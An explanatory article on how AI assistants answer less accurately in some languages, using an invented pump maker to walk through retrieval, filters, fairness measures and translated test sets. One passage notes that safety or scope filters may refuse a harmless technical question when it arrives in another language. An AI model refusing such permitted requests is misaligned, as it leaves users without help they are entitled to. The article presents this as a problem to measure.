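# Unequal accuracy of AI assistants across the languages their users write in

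## How an assistant answers in one language from documents in another

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, software that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a text piece by piece. Companies and public bodies use assistants on their help desks, where users may write in many languages but most of the manuals, laws or product sheets are in one, usually English. The *query language* is the language of the user's question, and the *documentation language* is the language of most of the documents. When the two differ, the assistant can give a wrong answer, refuse to answer or return the wrong document for a question it answers correctly in another language. The *cross-lingual gap* is the difference in a measured quality, such as accuracy, when the assistant receives the same questions in two languages.

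Assistants often have to answer in one language from documents in another. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of customer support, where questions arrive in the local language and the technical material is in a mixture of that language and English. Users of the Galicia Supercomputing Center in Spain have sent support requests in Spanish, Galician and English for over twenty years, and *FRAGATA* (Paramés-Estévez, Filloy-Montesino and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the centre now uses to search all of them.

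### An invented pump maker

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company makes industrial pumps and runs a support assistant that draws on 3,000 pages of English manuals. It has translated 400 of those pages into Spanish and none into Arabic or Swahili. The assistant's users write in all four languages.

A technician has to replace the seal that stops liquid from leaking out along the turning shaft of an HV-40 pump. The bolts that hold the seal need a particular torque, or turning force, because the pump leaks if they are too loose and the seal can crack if they are too tight. The technician asks in English, "Which seal fits the HV-40, and to what torque do I tighten its bolts?" The correct answer, seal S-118 at 25 newton metres (N·m), is in a table on a page that exists in English and Spanish. A colleague elsewhere asks the same question in Swahili, "Pampu ya HV-40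 inatumia seal gani, na bolti zake nizikaze kwa torque gani?", keeping the English words *seal* and *torque* as a mechanic might well do.

### Memory, documents and the languages of the training text

A model can *answer from memory*, using only what it learned in training, or use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system first searches a document collection and the model writes its answer from the passages found. Memory is a poor source for the pump question. The manufacturer's torque table may have been missing from the training text, or included only in an outdated edition, and the model can still produce a number that looks right. RAG can give the model the company's own page, but only if the search finds it. When the passages lack the answer, the model may supply one from memory unless the operator has instructed it to say that the documents do not contain it (*abstention*).

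How well a model handles a language, by either route, depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on. Much training text comes from the web, and the amount in each language is usually estimated from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table below compares each language's share of the archive with its share of the world's speakers. The shares for English, Spanish and Arabic come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) cites the Swahili page share, and the Swahili speaker share is a rough calculation from the United Nations figure of over 200 million speakers.

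| Query language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Manual pages at the invented pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 3,000 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 400 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Swahili | 0.01% | about 2.4% | 0 |

Training collections can lean further towards English than the web does. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, were in English. Few developers publish such a breakdown, so Takase and Honda estimated it for other models with downloadable parameters. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted how many were in each language. The method assumes that the mix of languages in a model's unprompted output matches the mix in its training text. This held reasonably well for Llama 2, for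 which they could check the estimate against the published figures. By this estimate, all the models they examined had trained on a much larger share of English than Common Crawl contains.

Swahili is a *low-resource language* in the sense that it has little digital text or test material for building and checking models. Definitions of the term vary. *LIMBA* (2024), a project on Sardinian, defines it by the lack of digital data, while *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found definitions that also draw on money and history, on linguistic knowledge and tools, and on how much say a community has in the technology built for it. The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Papiamentu, a Creole language of the Caribbean, has around 300,000 speakers and Swahili has several hundred times as many, yet both are low-resource. Arabic is harder to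 classify, because Amiraz and colleagues treat it as the low-resource language when paired with English, but its share of Common Crawl is some seventy times that of Swahili. A widely used ranking sorts languages into six classes instead of two, according to their Wikipedia articles and their entries in catalogues of language data. *Beyond Bilingual*, by Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), reports that English and Spanish are in the top class and Papiamentu is in the second lowest.

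The imbalance also affects how a model divides text for processing. A tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Its vocabulary is fixed before the model is put into use and includes a token for any sequence of letters that was frequent in the text it learned from. Common English words therefore tend to stay whole, while words from languages that were rarer in that text are split. Swahili grammar adds to the effect because a single verb can carry subject, tense, object and mood. The verb *nizikaze* in the technician's question, for example, means "should I tighten them". *The Token Tax* (2025) gives such verbs as an example of words that tokenizers often split.

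Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted 1.22 tokens per word in English and 1.87 in Swahili with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. Providers charge by the token, and extra tokens also take longer to generate and fill more of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Somide treats the ratio, about 1.5, as the surcharge for expressing the same meaning in Swahili. That is probably too high, because one Swahili word can express what takes four in English, so the same message needs fewer words. The effect is even smaller at the pump maker, where the manual passages are in English whatever language the user writes in. Only the question and the answer need extra tokens, unless the operator has the passages translated first.

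### The path of one question

**Language detection.** Many assistants first identify the language of the query to choose the language of the reply and the settings of later stages. The English question is easy to identify, but the Swahili one is short and contains two English words and a model code, and detectors handle such text badly. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight detectors and found them far less reliable on informal or mixed-language text than on clean sentences, and biased towards dominant languages such as English. In *Language Diversity* (2025), one detector defaulted to English on Reddit posts that mixed English with Yoruba, Kinyarwanda or Amharic. If that happens to the Swahili question, the technician may get a reply in English, and any later stage with language-specific settings will use the wrong ones. Detection also has to run on every message, because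 multilingual users switch languages mid-conversation, as Bush and colleagues observed among students in Curaçao and Aruba.

**Scope and safety filters.** Next, the system checks whether it should answer at all. The pump maker has set up one filter to block non-technical questions and another to block harmful content. Operators can buy ready-made filters, such as Bedrock Guardrails from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Its content filters can examine both the user's question and the model's answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A change of query language can make a filter miss content it should block or block content it should allow, so the assistant may refuse a harmless question about a seal (*over-refusal*).

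The product's coverage of the pump maker's four languages depends on the version. According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the company has tuned and tested the newer "Standard" filters for forbidden topics in English, Spanish and Arabic, but has only tested them in Swahili. The older "Classic" version covers English, French and Spanish, and AWS warns that its filters are "ineffective" in languages it does not support. An operator using Classic would have a scope filter that works for only two of its four groups of users.

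To make the manuals searchable, the system first cuts them into short, overlapping passages, because the models that process them accept only a limited length of text and represent a focused passage more precisely. For each passage, such a model computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The list has 384 numbers in the Galician system and 1,024 in the one that Amiraz and colleagues built. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the system computes an embedding for each question and looks for the nearest passages. Models trained on many languages place them all in one common space, so a Swahili question can in principle be close to an English passage about the same seal. A change of query language can weaken that match, and the right passage then ranks lower in the results.

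Embeddings have a weakness that matters to a pump maker. They capture meaning, and in meaning "HV-40" and "HV-45" are almost the same thing. Paramés-Estévez and colleagues point out that exact word matching remains decisive for technical identifiers, and their system therefore runs an old-fashioned word search in parallel and merges the two lists by rank. Each passage gets the score

w₁ / (k + rank by meaning) + w₂ / (k + rank by words)

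where w₁ and w₂ set the weight of each list and k is a constant that softens the advantage of the very top places. Suppose that both weights are 1, that k is 60, and that the Swahili question leaves the correct English page only thirtieth by meaning. The words "HV-40", "seal" and "torque" still match, and put the page first by words. Its score is 1/90 + 1/61, or about 0.027, which beats any passage that only the search by meaning has found, since even the best of those gets 1/61, or 0.016. An Arabic-speaking technician who spells everything in Arabic letters, the model name included, loses this help altogether. The word search finds nothing in the English and Spanish manuals, and the correct page stays thirtieth.

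**Reranking.** A system like that of Amiraz and colleagues passes only the twenty best passages to a *reranker*, so a page in thirtieth place is dropped. The reranker is a second model that processes the question together with one passage at a time and scores the passage's relevance. This is more precise than comparing two embeddings computed separately, but it takes more computation, so the reranker works on a short list. The five passages with the highest scores go to the model that writes the answer. For the English question, the page with the HV-40 table should rank first, ahead of the similar page for the HV-45. A reranker may order the same passages differently when the question is in Swahili. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *LAMAR* that when a page exists in several languages, as this one does in English and Spanish, the query language can affect which version ranks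 first (a form of *language preference*). Even a good reranker cannot recover a page that the search missed, because it only reorders the passages it receives.

To write the answer, the model receives the question, the five passages and an instruction to reply in the user's language. For the English question, it mostly has to copy a part number and a torque from the table. For the Swahili question, it has to match the Swahili request to the English table and then write the result in Swahili, and it can fail at either step even when it has the correct page. The dictionary word for a seal, *muhuri*, usually means an official stamp, so a reply that uses it may confuse a mechanic. A good reply would be as short as "Tumia seal S-118; kaza bolti kwa 25 N·m" (use seal S-118; tighten the bolts to 25 N·m).

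Some designs try to make this stage easier by translating the passages before the model writes. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) describes a system for answering questions in languages such as Korean or Finnish from mostly English documents. After reranking the passages, the system detects their language, translates them, and labels each translation by its quality. Translation means the model no longer has to read in one language and answer in another, but it can introduce errors in terms or figures.

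A last filter may compare the finished answer with the retrieved passages and hold back statements they do not support. In AWS's product, this check covers English, French and Spanish. Suppose the search misses the HV-40 page and the model supplies 40 N·m from memory. The check could catch the wrong torque in a reply to the English-speaking technician, but the pump maker could not count on it to catch the same figure in Swahili or Arabic.

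## Deciding what counts as unequal service

An audit of the pump maker's assistant will produce an accuracy figure for each query language, and the figures will almost never be identical. The operator has to decide before testing how to express the difference, how much of it to accept and whose questions to test, because someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a measure that makes the results look acceptable.

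### Measures of the gap

Suppose for now that all the company's users write in English or Spanish. The auditor tests the assistant with *parallel questions*, a set in which each question appears in both languages with the same meaning. The assistant answers 96% correctly in English and 92% in Spanish. Its error rates are therefore 4% and 8%, so a technician who writes in Spanish gets wrong answers twice as often as a colleague who writes in English. The gap looks much smaller when expressed as the difference in accuracy, which is 4 percentage points, or as the ratio of accuracies, which is 92/96, or 0.96.

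If 90% of users write in English, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 92 = 95.6%. An operator who watches only this figure will not notice the gap, and might well miss a much larger one, since the figure would still be 94.6% if Spanish accuracy were 82%.

The three measures also behave differently at other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Spanish | Difference | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates |
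|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 96% | 92% | 4 points | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2 points | 0.998 | 2.0 |

The ratio of error rates can cause needless alarm when errors are rare. In the bottom row, Spanish speakers again get twice as many wrong answers, but that is only two more per thousand questions. An audit should therefore report the accuracy in each language, the difference between them, and the ratio of error rates. The ratio of accuracies adds little, because it is close to 1 whenever both accuracies are high.

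These figures don't show whether the assistant fails on the same questions in both languages. An auditor can measure this with the *loss rate*, the share of questions answered correctly in the reference language (the one with which the auditor compares the others) that the assistant answers wrongly in another. For example, an assistant might answer 960 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 920 in Spanish. If all 920 are among the 960, it answers 40 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish, a loss rate of 4.2%. With the same accuracies, if the 920 include all 40 questions it gets wrong in English, that number rises to 80 and the loss rate to 8.3%. Calculating the loss rate also gives the auditor a list of specific questions to investigate.

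In *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024) asked ChatGPT in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get in Canada, and compared each answer with the 11 vaccines in the Canadian government's standard. The English answer named ten of them and the Chinese answer seven, three fewer. But the Chinese answer left out four vaccines that the English one included, such as polio, and named one that the English answer missed, for human papillomavirus. If each vaccine counts as a question, the loss rate is four in ten.

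Other languages did worse. The Arabic answer named five vaccines and omitted six, while the English answer omitted only one. In Tamil, Somali, Igbo and Gujarati, the chatbot named no vaccines in any of three attempts, and in Igbo it wrote about children's books and birth control. These results come from a single question put to GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, and the researchers relied on Google Translate to translate the question and the answers. The results are therefore better evidence of what a gap can look like than of how large gaps are now.

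*Cross-lingual consistency* is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in two languages, whether or not the answer is right. In the 96/92 example it could be anywhere from 88% to 96%. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) used consistency to compare the safety and quality of four models' answers across 74 languages. Measuring consistency requires no answer key, so an operator can do it with questions that users have actually asked. When a question has one right answer and the two replies differ, at least one of them is wrong. Matching replies are much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because an assistant can give the same wrong torque in all four languages.

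With more than two languages, evaluators also have to decide how to combine the results. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, describe a researcher who tests two models in 15 languages and finds one better in ten, the other better in three, and a tie in two. Researchers in this position usually picked the model with the higher plain average, and Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that justified the choice. Evaluators can instead compare the models by their *worst-served language*, the one with the lowest score. On a question-answering test that Choudhury and Deshpande re-examined, the model XLM-R averaged 65.1 and its rival MMTE averaged 58.1, but XLM-R's lowest score in any language was 31.9, compared with 49.9 for MMTE.

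Judging an assistant by its worst-served language makes the verdict depend on one score, which may come from a small or badly translated test set and will often have a wide confidence interval. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking whether the test set for such an outlier is reliable before applying any standard to it.

An average, for its part, depends on its weights. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make the choice explicit with a formula in which a language with n speakers gets the weight

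n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

When τ is 1, languages count in proportion to their number of speakers, and when it is 0, they count equally. The pump maker has nine English-speaking users for every Spanish-speaking one, so its average is 95.6% at τ = 1, 95.0% at τ = 0.5 and 94.0% at τ = 0. The choice of τ matters more for deciding where to spend money. Blasi and colleagues asked which languages would raise their global score most if technology for them improved. Weighting by speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, a middle setting favoured Amharic and Yoruba, and a setting close to equal weights favoured languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

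### Which gaps to accept

The operator also needs a standard for judging a gap, and reasonable standards lead to different conclusions. Suppose the pump maker can replace its current assistant with one of three new versions, and 70% of its users write in English, 20% in Spanish, 7% in Arabic and 3% in Swahili. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Version | English | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili | Average, weighted by users |
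|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 92.2% |
| A | 97% | 93% | 84% | 72% | 94.5% |
| B | 94% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 92.4% |
| C | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78.0% |

Version A has the best average, but only version C meets a standard of *equal accuracy*. There is a good case for equality. The customer in Tanzania paid as much for the pump as the customer in Texas, and people who write to a tax office in a minority language pay the same taxes as everyone else. A gap can also persist because people who get poor answers stop asking, which gives the company less reason to improve the service for them. Choudhury and Deshpande call equal accuracy a desirable long-term goal, but warn that insisting on it can mean choosing a model that is less accurate overall, since languages have very unequal amounts of training text.

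Version C is an extreme case of this. It is less accurate than version B in every language, including Swahili, so choosing it for its equality would harm everyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, raise it against much of the research on fair algorithms, which defines fairness as a small gap between groups. A developer can satisfy that definition by making the system worse for the group it serves best. Scoring each language relative to the best one, as Blasi and colleagues do where a task has no attainable maximum, has the same problem. If English accuracy falls from 96% to 92%, the Spanish score rises from 0.96 to 1 even though the Spanish answers have not improved.

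A loss for the best-served group is not always levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise losses that help no one else. Version B is one point worse in English than the present assistant and ten points better in Swahili. The two changes may be connected, because training one model on many languages can slightly reduce its performance in the largest of them. If they are, the company faces a trade-off. Mittelstadt and colleagues also allow that levelling down may be justified as a temporary tactic, such as when developers hold back a model's performance for the main customer group until it works acceptably for the others. They think it is seldom appropriate where one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. A correct torque value in English takes nothing from the Swahili-speaking technician, although translators and testers are paid from a limited budget that the company can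 move between languages.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a *minimum for every language*. They draw on a view they trace to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that justice requires everyone to have enough and that inequality above that level is tolerable. This standard suits the pump maker, because a wrong torque can crack a seal however accurate the assistant is in other languages. At a minimum of 80%, only version B passes. At 90% none does, and the company should not offer the assistant in Swahili without some further safeguard. The minimum is difficult to set. It should depend on what a wrong answer does to the user, so questions about torque need a higher minimum than questions about delivery times. Once every language is above the minimum, this standard does not limit the remaining gap, even if it is wide.

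*Priority for the worst served* also selects version B, whose lowest accuracy is the highest of the three. Choudhury and Deshpande favour this rule, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls, and show that it can be justified even to someone who cares only about averages. The mix of languages among an assistant's users changes over time, but average accuracy can never fall below accuracy in the worst-served language, so the version with the highest minimum has the best guaranteed average. Applied strictly, however, the rule would justify losing ten points in English to gain one in Swahili, as long as Swahili stayed the lowest. A milder form gives extra weight to gains for the worst served but still counts everyone else's.

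Finally, the company could ask only for *improvement over what those users had before*. Version A passes because it is better than the present assistant in all four languages, while version B fails by one point in English. The argument for this standard is that nobody loses and that progress in English need not wait for progress in Swahili. What users had before includes services other than an assistant, so if the pump maker closes a telephone line staffed by Swahili speakers when it launches the assistant, it should compare the assistant with the telephone line. An operator should also check that an improvement is real. Choudhury and Deshpande cite a finding that using mBERT, an early multilingual model, was worse than using no pretrained model at all for the 30% of languages with the least training text.

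Some critics set a stricter condition, which Choudhury and Deshpande call the desert principle. It excuses a gap only if the gap reflects how much work people have put into each language, such as building test sets, and not features of the language. This condition is nearly circular when used to judge a company, because the pump maker itself chose which languages to translate its manuals into.

For an assistant whose errors can damage equipment or injure someone, a sensible way to combine these standards is to first set a minimum accuracy for each kind of question, then choose the version that meets those minimums and does best in the worst-served language, and publish the remaining gap between languages. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to state which principle they follow and what they assume, and the same advice applies to operators.

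### Whose questions, and compared with what

Usage logs are an incomplete guide to which languages to test because they record only the people who use the assistant. A technician who got a useless reply in Swahili may now telephone a colleague, or write in English and appear in the log as an English speaker. A company that measures demand by the log may then decide not to test Swahili because poor service has driven Swahili speakers away. It can check the log against the number of pumps it has delivered to Kenya and Tanzania, and interview people who avoid the assistant to learn what they would ask. Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish between treating a language as an entity, with scores on a fixed set of tests, and treating it as a group of users, for whom only usefulness counts. They adopt the first view because researchers test models that way, but an audit of a deployed assistant needs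 the second.

Service can also differ among speakers of the same language. Using tests on questions in different spoken varieties, Blasi and colleagues estimated that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Performance differed little among the spoken varieties of Arabic, but it was worse in all of them than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. A test set in formal Arabic could therefore overstate how well assistants serve people who write as they speak.

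A test set also needs questions in mixed-language writing like the technician's, because questions in pure textbook Swahili would miss any problems that mixing causes. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends reporting results by language, and where relevant by dialect or script, instead of merging them into one score. The document covers tests for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a merged score can hide weak results in one language in accuracy tests too.

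Few operators can test every language in depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for more, and at least a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. The pump maker has only four languages, so it can give them all full coverage. A city government whose residents speak a hundred languages will need tiers, and should assign languages to them by the harm an error could do as well as by the number of speakers.

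The usual reference language is English, which is reasonable as long as the facts come from English documents. But suppose the company's distributor in Peru has written a notice in Spanish about running the HV-40 at high altitude, and nobody has translated it. Then English speakers are the ones likely to get a wrong answer. A loss rate that uses English as its reference doesn't count these errors, because it excludes questions that the assistant gets wrong in English. It is better to record the original language of each question's source and count losses in both directions. The auditor should also grade every answer against a key drawn from the source, never against the assistant's English answer.

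A test set translated from English leaves out questions that English speakers seldom need to ask. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) give the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. A health test translated from English may contain little about it, so a good score in Hindi would reveal little about the answers Indian patients get. They recommend testing an assistant on the subject people will use it for and in the region where they will use it.

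### Law and public commitments

Article 21 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, explicitly including language. Under Article 51, the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and, when they implement EU law, to member states. It may therefore cover a public authority's assistant, but a private pump maker is not among its addressees. Article 21 provides no way to measure a gap in accuracy between languages and sets no limit on its size.

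A ban on discrimination does not always rule out levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. They describe EU law as much more complex on this point, because it aims at real equality of opportunity as well as identical treatment.

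Official-language duties are more specific. Article 41 of the EU Charter gives everyone the right to write to EU institutions in any language of the EU treaties and receive an answer in that language. In Canada, section 20 of the constitution's Charter of Rights and Freedoms entitles the public to service in English or French from the head offices of federal institutions. Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that chatbots should perform similarly in the two languages to support such rights. When they asked ChatGPT how to open a bank account, it listed ten steps in English and eight in French. When they asked it to choose a bank, it named one in French, but in English it first asked what mattered to the user. An accuracy score would not measure that difference in how much say the user has. The difference may also be chance, because they report only one such conversation in each language.

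Legal duties can be a poor guide to where service is worst. The French answer to the vaccine question included between 61% and 80% of the vaccines. The Tamil answer included none, but Tamil, unlike French, is not an official language of Canada.

The most direct public commitment to multilingual testing was made at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies committed to strengthen the testing of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. This is one of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and the other concerns data on how people use AI. The companies behind them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, according to *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*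 (The Asia Group, 2026).

The commitments are voluntary. The Indian ministry, quoted by Global Government Forum in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), describes collaboration on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" that leaves the companies flexibility in their methods. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international disclosure scheme for AI developers. The companies promised better testing but set no minimum accuracy and no limit on the gap between languages. Bhatia and colleagues consider the commitment a major step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise, and they call for independent tests and published results. Even detailed results from a developer would cover only its model, so the pump maker would still have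 to test its own search, filters and manuals in Swahili.

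## Writing the same test questions in every language

To compare its four languages, the pump maker needs test questions in each. It can have software translate English questions, pay professionals to translate them, ask speakers of each language to write their own, or use questions that users have already sent.

| Source of the questions | Same meaning in every language | Worded as users write | Covers local subjects |
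|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Mostly, with more errors in some languages | No | Only those in the original |
| Professional translation | Nearly always | No | Only those in the original |
| Questions first written in each language | No | Partly | Yes |
| Questions from logs | No | Yes | Yes, for people who already use the assistant |

Translation is the only direct way to produce the same test questions in every language. User logs can show how often the assistant fails Swahili speakers, but if those speakers mostly ask about repairs while English speakers mostly ask about prices, the difference between the two failure rates can't be attributed to language alone.

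### How a bad translation creates a false gap

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave eleven models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM, a test that professional translators had put into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French. Most of the difference came from errors in the test and its scoring. The scoring program misread French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand, and fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. Correcting faulty questions added another 8.4 points. The gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250.

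The faults in the questions were often small. One English problem asked how many girls were not in the scouts, and the German translation left out the "not". In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". A model that solves the German problem correctly is then marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the English key. Some gaps remained after all the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, still solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

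To find faulty questions, Peter and colleagues looked for those that most strong models failed in translation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, and repeated the process or reworded the English if models still failed. An operator can use the same check, but it catches only errors that make most strong models fail. It missed a German problem that had Thursday in place of Tuesday, because most models inferred the intended day. Revising only the questions that models fail also tends to raise scores, and it may replace a correct translation that was simply hard for models in that language.

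Errors are common in machine translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined three English tests that had been machine-translated with DeepL into official EU languages. Four language models marked errors in the translations. In one Danish question, for example, a stopping distance had become a stopping time. GPT-5.2, whose markings agreed best with those of professional linguists, found errors in 63% of the translations. Eight models then answered the questions in English and in translation. When a translation contained an error, accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower, after allowing for whether the same model had solved the English original. These figures imply an overall loss of about 4 points, as large as the gap between 96% in English and 92% in Spanish in the pump maker's example.

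This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may be harder in other ways too. The errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models, which helps someone choosing between models but not an auditor, who needs to know the size of the gap.

Correcting a translation can also lower scores. For *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, two bilingual medical experts reviewed every machine translation. They rated the translations 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, but their corrections raised models' scores in some cases and lowered them in others. On multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, the average change, up or down, was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The experts changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu. Some of the change in Zulu scores may therefore be chance, since random rises and falls do not cancel out when only their sizes are averaged.

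Evaluators still use tests with poor translations, even though *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that frontier models now translate better than the older tools behind some widely used multilingual tests. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an Icelandic science test with a half-translated question and a wrong word for "protist", a kind of microscopic organism. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test covering 31 languages, every model's average score was between 2% and 34% lower with machine translations than with human ones. Professional translation is therefore safer, although the errors in MGSM show that it needs checking too.

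### Questions that belong to one country

Even a perfect translation can distort a comparison if the questions depend on knowledge of one country. MMLU, a widely used English test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages.

The team first put the whole test through Google Translate, which they preferred to a language model partly because models tend to favour text they generated themselves. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers corrected parts of eleven others. For ten more languages, including Swahili, the team used professional translations that OpenAI had published. Developers such as Anthropic report scores by language on these translations, according to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*. The remaining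 16 languages have only machine translation. The volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language, so most of the test in languages such as Turkish and Ukrainian is also unedited machine translation. A lower score in Turkish than in Swahili could therefore be partly due to the test's translation.

To identify culture-bound questions, 200 annotators examined 50 English questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people judged each question. The team labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They gave 28% of the questions this label. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Only about 3% of the science, technology and mathematics questions were culturally sensitive.

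Singh and colleagues carried these labels over to every language and recommend reporting results for the two groups of questions separately. An auditor should compare the accuracy gap between two languages within each group. If a model is less accurate in Swahili than in English only on the culturally sensitive questions, the subject matter is a more likely cause than the language alone. Comparing a model's accuracy between the two groups would be misleading because the culturally sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models score higher anyway.

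Writing questions originally in each language avoids this bias towards one country. *MultiLoKo* has 500 questions for each language, on subjects that matter to its speakers. For some languages, a model's score on these local questions differed by up to 22 points from its score on questions translated from English. But the local questions differ between languages, so a low score may only mean that the questions were harder.

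Whether a translated test can replace a local one depends on the subject. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translated MMLU and on seven sets of questions written in Nordic and Baltic languages. The two rankings agreed closely for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams (0.89, where 1 is an identical order), but much less for questions about Swedish people and events (0.51). Those questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the difference. For the pump maker, these results favour translation, since a bolt needs the same torque in every country. Questions about mains voltage, local safety rules or climate need more care.

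### What polished questions hide

Translators write test questions in complete, correctly spelt sentences, but a technician with a leaking pump may send five misspelt words in a mixture of two languages. An assistant that handles the translated questions equally well in every language may not handle messages like the technician's equally well.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that imitates human typing errors using each language's keyboard layout. The researchers used it to add errors to questions from several tests, which they then gave to 18 models with downloadable parameters. With errors in 10% of the words, Google's Gemma models lost 9.7% of their score in Arabic and 10.6% in Bengali, but nothing in English. Tests with clean text would have missed this. The pattern was different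 for Alibaba's Qwen models, which lost about 5.5% in both English and Arabic but 17.5% in Bengali. The tool covers 12 languages, but not Spanish or Swahili, and it imitates typing on physical keyboards, not phones. Human judges also found its Arabic errors no more natural than random ones.

Mixing languages in a query can make document search less accurate. For *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), native Chinese speakers rewrote English search queries in a mixture of Chinese and English, and a second person checked each one. The documents stayed in English. The researchers scored each search out of 100 by how high the relevant documents ranked. In a collection of biomedical articles, the score fell from 67 to 50 with a search model designed mainly for English, and from 95 to 90 with the best multilingual model. In searches for computer code, the multilingual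 model's score barely fell.

Zeng and colleagues compared mixed queries with English ones, so their results do not show that mixed queries do worse than purely Chinese ones. At the pump maker, mixing may help, because the word search then has English terms to match. The company has to test both versions to find out.

### Searching for questions that fail

When an assistant is good, a random sample of questions contains few failures, and developers need failures to know what to repair. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, built an automatic search for questions that models answer correctly in English but not in another language. It starts with an English question from an existing test and a translation of it. A language model then writes an extra sentence that leaves the correct answer unchanged but hints at a wrong one. For the seal question, this might be "The HV-45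 beside it uses seal S-120." The program adds the sentence to both versions, and a panel of cheaper models answers them. Each pair of questions gets the score

(accuracy in English)^γ − accuracy in the other language

where accuracy is the share of the panel that answers correctly. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which increases the penalty when a model fails in English. With five models and γ = 2, a pair that all five answer correctly in English and one answers correctly in Swahili scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If only four are correct in English, the score drops to 0.64 − 0.2 = 0.44. The program keeps pairs above a threshold, adds further sentences to the most promising of the others, and tries again.

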